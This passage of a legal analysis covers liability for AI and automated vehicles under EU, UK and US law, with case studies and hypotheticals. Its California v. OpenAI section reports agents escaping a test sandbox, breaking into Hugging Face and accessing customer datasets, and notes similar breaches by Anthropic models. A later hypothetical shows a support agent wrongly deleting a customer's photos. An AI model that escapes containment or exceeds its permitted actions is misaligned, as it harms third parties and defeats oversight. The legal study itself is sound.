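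Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can become a provider without building anything new, if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A shop that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all of a provider's duties while knowing little about the model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, addresses this lack of information. The original provider now has to give the new provider adequate technical documents, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. These obligations don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever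 supplies its model or tools, though a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses has little reason to sign one. Free and open-source components are exempt from this rule unless they are general-purpose models.

The amendments also postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In December 2026, a builder therefore can't assume that a supplier has to provide this information, and should ask for it in the contract.

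### Type-approved vehicles

In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the carmaker can sell vehicles built to it, a process called type approval. The EU AI Act largely leaves these vehicles to their own rules, so its articles on human oversight and supply-chain duties don't apply to them directly. Article 109 of the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle safety rules for AI components.

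Fully automated vehicles already have technical rules of this kind. In March 2026, the European Union (2026) added separate specifications for systems that park a car without a driver. Carmakers must therefore look for their duties in the vehicle rules, which may adopt the AI Act's requirements at different times and in different words.

Many countries base type approval on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car has to check that the driver is available, stop if the driver doesn't respond, and record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on tests, a safety case and an audit of the company. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead.

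UN regulations determine whether a company may sell a vehicle. National law still decides who pays for a crash and whom to prosecute.

### Product liability for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers software, including AI, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. An injured person may be able to claim against both the carmaker and the maker of a defective component. Each can be liable for the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other.

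A contract can divide the cost of compensation between companies, but it can't remove an injured person's claim. Product Law Perspective (2026) therefore advises businesses to review their contracts with suppliers and customers. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, the maker of a final product can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company. A carmaker that agrees to this takes on the cost of the software company's mistakes.

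Manufacturers normally aren't liable for a defect that arises after they sell a product, but they remain liable if it comes from software they control, an update, or the lack of one. This rule suits products that manufacturers can change remotely. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. An injured person generally has three years to sue, so a manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months may no longer have the evidence to defend itself.

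All 27 member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm update, explains that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, following a correction to the original text. As of the first week of December, no court has had a chance to apply it. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software on its own was a product.

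The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. Businesses can't claim, so the shop couldn't use the directive to make a model supplier cover its losses from wrong prices.

### Britain's protection for the person in the seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car can be authorised only if one company becomes its authorised self-driving entity, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The car must drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. If a car has no one in it who could take over, a licensed operator has to oversee its journeys.

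The Act calls a person who is in the car and able to take over the "user-in-charge". While an authorised feature is driving, that person can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding. The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

Responsibility follows the powers each party has, because someone the law allows to stop watching the road can't also have a duty to catch every mistake. The protection for such users doesn't cover driver assistance, and it isn't yet available; the government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

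### California's notices to driverless car companies

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company responsible for such a car. The company has to pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The law sets no fine for each notice, so notices are useful mainly as evidence. A single bad turn is a minor offence, but 40 similar notices could justify restricting a permit. This approach suits a fleet better than ticketing does, because one software fault can cause the same violation in thousands of cars.

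### Three legal cases

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks. In March 2019, eight months before federal investigators finished their report, a county prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging the company. In 2020, a grand jury charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

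*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that required him to watch the road. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

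In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. If calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. It would not change how the jury divided fault.

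**California v. OpenAI.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

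Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

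OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. This defense doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what the company knew and disclosed.

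The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more. The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations are still unproven.

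### Whether blame falls on the nearest human

The part of a car that crumples in a crash protects the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can serve a similar purpose for a machine, by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails. Her argument has four steps:

1. Many people and machines share control of a complex automated system.
2. The person nearest to an accident often had little information, time or power to prevent it.
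3. Press coverage and official accounts concentrate on that person anyway.
4. The technology, and the people who designed and managed it, therefore escape blame that they should share.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the gauge the operators relied on gave a misleading reading, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The press blamed human error.

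Elish also explains how certification can shift blame to the pilot. Under the rules for aircraft, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, as it did when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the autopilot has still met its standard and only the pilot appears to have failed.

The three cases give her argument mixed support.

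| Case | What the nearest person could do | Who faced the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Brake, if she was watching the road | The operator has a conviction, and prosecutors did not charge Uber |
| Benavides | Steer and brake, with a duty to watch | The driver had most of the fault, and Tesla faces most of the known damages |
| OpenAI | Nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one | The state is suing the company |

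The criminal outcome in Tempe fits Elish's pattern. Uber chose the braking delay, switched off the factory braking and cut the crew to one operator, yet only the operator was charged. The federal investigation fits less well because, although it identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause, it also listed Uber's failures.

Elish's second premise is only partly true of the Tempe operator, who couldn't change the software but had a brake pedal, and would have had time to start responding if she had been watching the road. She was paid to watch it, but a television show was streaming on her phone. Elish wrote before the final report established this, when it was still plausible that the operator had been looking at the car's display.

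The main reply to Elish is that some operators neglect a duty they could have performed. McGee, too, had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear instruction to pay attention. Elish partly accepts this, since she agrees that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The reply justifies blaming the operator in Tempe, but not blaming her alone. Uber could have expected her attention to lapse and could have discovered the problem by reviewing the cabin recordings.

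An assessor can separate faults in the design from faults in the operator's conduct by imagining another trained person in the same seat. If most people would have failed too, disciplining the operator won't prevent the next accident, and the design needs to change. If most would have coped, the operator's conduct matters more. In the case of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, many people would probably have lost concentration at times during a long shift alone, but far fewer would have watched a show.

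The Benavides verdict counts against the third premise, since the jury blamed the manufacturer and not only the driver. Elish allows for such outcomes. She expects misplaced blame mainly right after a well-publicised accident, and this verdict came after six years of investigation and argument. She also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the US, and doesn't offer a theory of legal liability.

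The OpenAI case lacks the nearby operator her argument requires. Software agents may often create the opposite problem, in which a company blames the agent because no person took the action. California barred one version of that defence in 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability there by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute that it caused the harm.

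People who approve an AI model's actions and remote assistants who help vehicles may now be the most likely to be wrongly blamed. The assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals will be easy to identify. Before blaming that person, investigators need to know how clear the images were, how the question appeared on the screen and how much time pressure the company applied.

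### A voice assistant that turns off the headlights

Suppose a driver on a dark road asks a voice assistant to turn off the reading lights and it also turns off the headlights, as happened in the Lynk & Co crash. Suppose also that the carmaker bought the language model from one company and the headlight controller from another. The duties could be divided as follows.

| Party | Duty before release | When it should bear responsibility |
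|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Tell the carmaker about known errors, such as confusing similar commands | It hid a known error or changed the model without notice |
| Controller supplier | Build and test the block on turning off headlights outside Park | The carmaker specified the block and it didn't work |
| Carmaker | Decide what the assistant can control, test vague requests and provide a manual switch | It connected the headlights without an effective block |
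| Driver | Watch the road and know the manual control | The driver had time to use an obvious switch and ignored it |

The carmaker bears most of the responsibility. Any language model will sometimes misunderstand a request, and only the carmaker knew that this one could control the headlights. The driver could reasonably expect a request about reading lights to be harmless, and had only seconds to recover.

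If the crash injured someone in the EU, and the car went on sale after the new directive took effect, that person could claim against the carmaker without proving fault. The carmaker could try to recover the money from whichever supplier had caused the defect. The AI Act normally excludes convenience features from its definition of a safety component, but it includes features that would endanger people if they malfunctioned, so this assistant would probably count as a safety component. Because the product is a car, the detailed requirements would still have to come from the vehicle rules.

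In Britain, the driver would not have the legal protection given to a user-in-charge, because no authorised self-driving feature was in control. Police could consider charging the driver for driving without lights. The carmaker's log would be important evidence, because it could show that the driver never asked for the headlights to go off and had asked for them to be turned back on.

### An agent that deletes a customer's data

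Suppose a storage company runs a support agent built on a model it bought from a supplier. A wedding photographer asks the agent to remove duplicate files. The agent compares file names instead of contents and deletes 3,000 wedding photos and 500 family photos, none of which were duplicates. The company keeps deleted files for seven days, but the photographer doesn't notice until the tenth day, when the photos can no longer be recovered.

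The storage company should bear most of the responsibility because it gave the agent permission to delete files and chose how long to keep deleted ones. It could have used ordinary code to compare the files' contents before deleting anything, or kept deleted files for 60 days. The model supplier has a duty to disclose known weaknesses, but it couldn't see these files or extend the recovery period.

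The photographer's share of responsibility depends on what the agent displayed. Approving the request was reasonable if the screen showed only "Remove 3,500 duplicates?", but if it showed pairs of plainly different pictures, the photographer had a fair chance to catch the mistake. Keeping a second copy would also have been wise, but the company sells storage to customers who rely on it to keep their files.

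To establish all this, investigators need the original request, the list of files, the approval screen, the commands the agent ran and the version of the model. The company should save these as soon as the customer complains. It should also suspend permanent deletion for every customer until it knows the cause, because the agent may have made the same mistake in other accounts.

Under the new EU directive, the photographer could claim for the deleted family photos without proving fault because they are private data, though a court might award little for pictures with no market value. The wedding photos are professional data, so a claim for them would depend on the contract and national law, and the company's terms may cap what it pays. EU data protection law could also apply because the pictures show identifiable people. The company would then have to tell the photographer about the loss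 promptly, and the photographer might have to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

### Questions the law leaves open

It is unclear when a language model's mistake makes the model defective. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A brake that fails once in 1,000 uses is plainly defective, but a model that misreads one vague request in 1,000 may be among the best available, and its supplier may have warned about such errors. A court could find that the model was sound and the product built around it was defective, or it could hold both companies liable.

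The new directive may apply to a car sold in 2025 if the carmaker sends it a new voice assistant in 2027 and the update amounts to a substantial modification. Courts will have to decide how large a change must be to count as substantial.

The law is also unsettled for claims that require proof of fault. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so these claims depend on each country's rules. Those rules developed for human conduct and don't settle how carefully a person has to supervise an AI agent. For example, a user who chose "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt may have been careless, or may have done what the designers should have expected.

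Remote assistants can work in a different country from the cars they help. If an assistant in the Philippines gives a wrong answer and a car in Texas hits a child, it is uncertain whether the assistant committed an offence in Texas and whether the state could bring them to trial. Suing or restricting the company would be much easier, and the company can do more to prevent further wrong answers.

In California's case against OpenAI, the court may rule on whether careless testing of AI models can be a public nuisance, an interference with rights the public shares. If the court accepts this claim, AI companies could face lawsuits over how they run tests as well as over the products they sell. But the parties might settle, or the court might decide the case based on OpenAI's public statements, without resolving the question.
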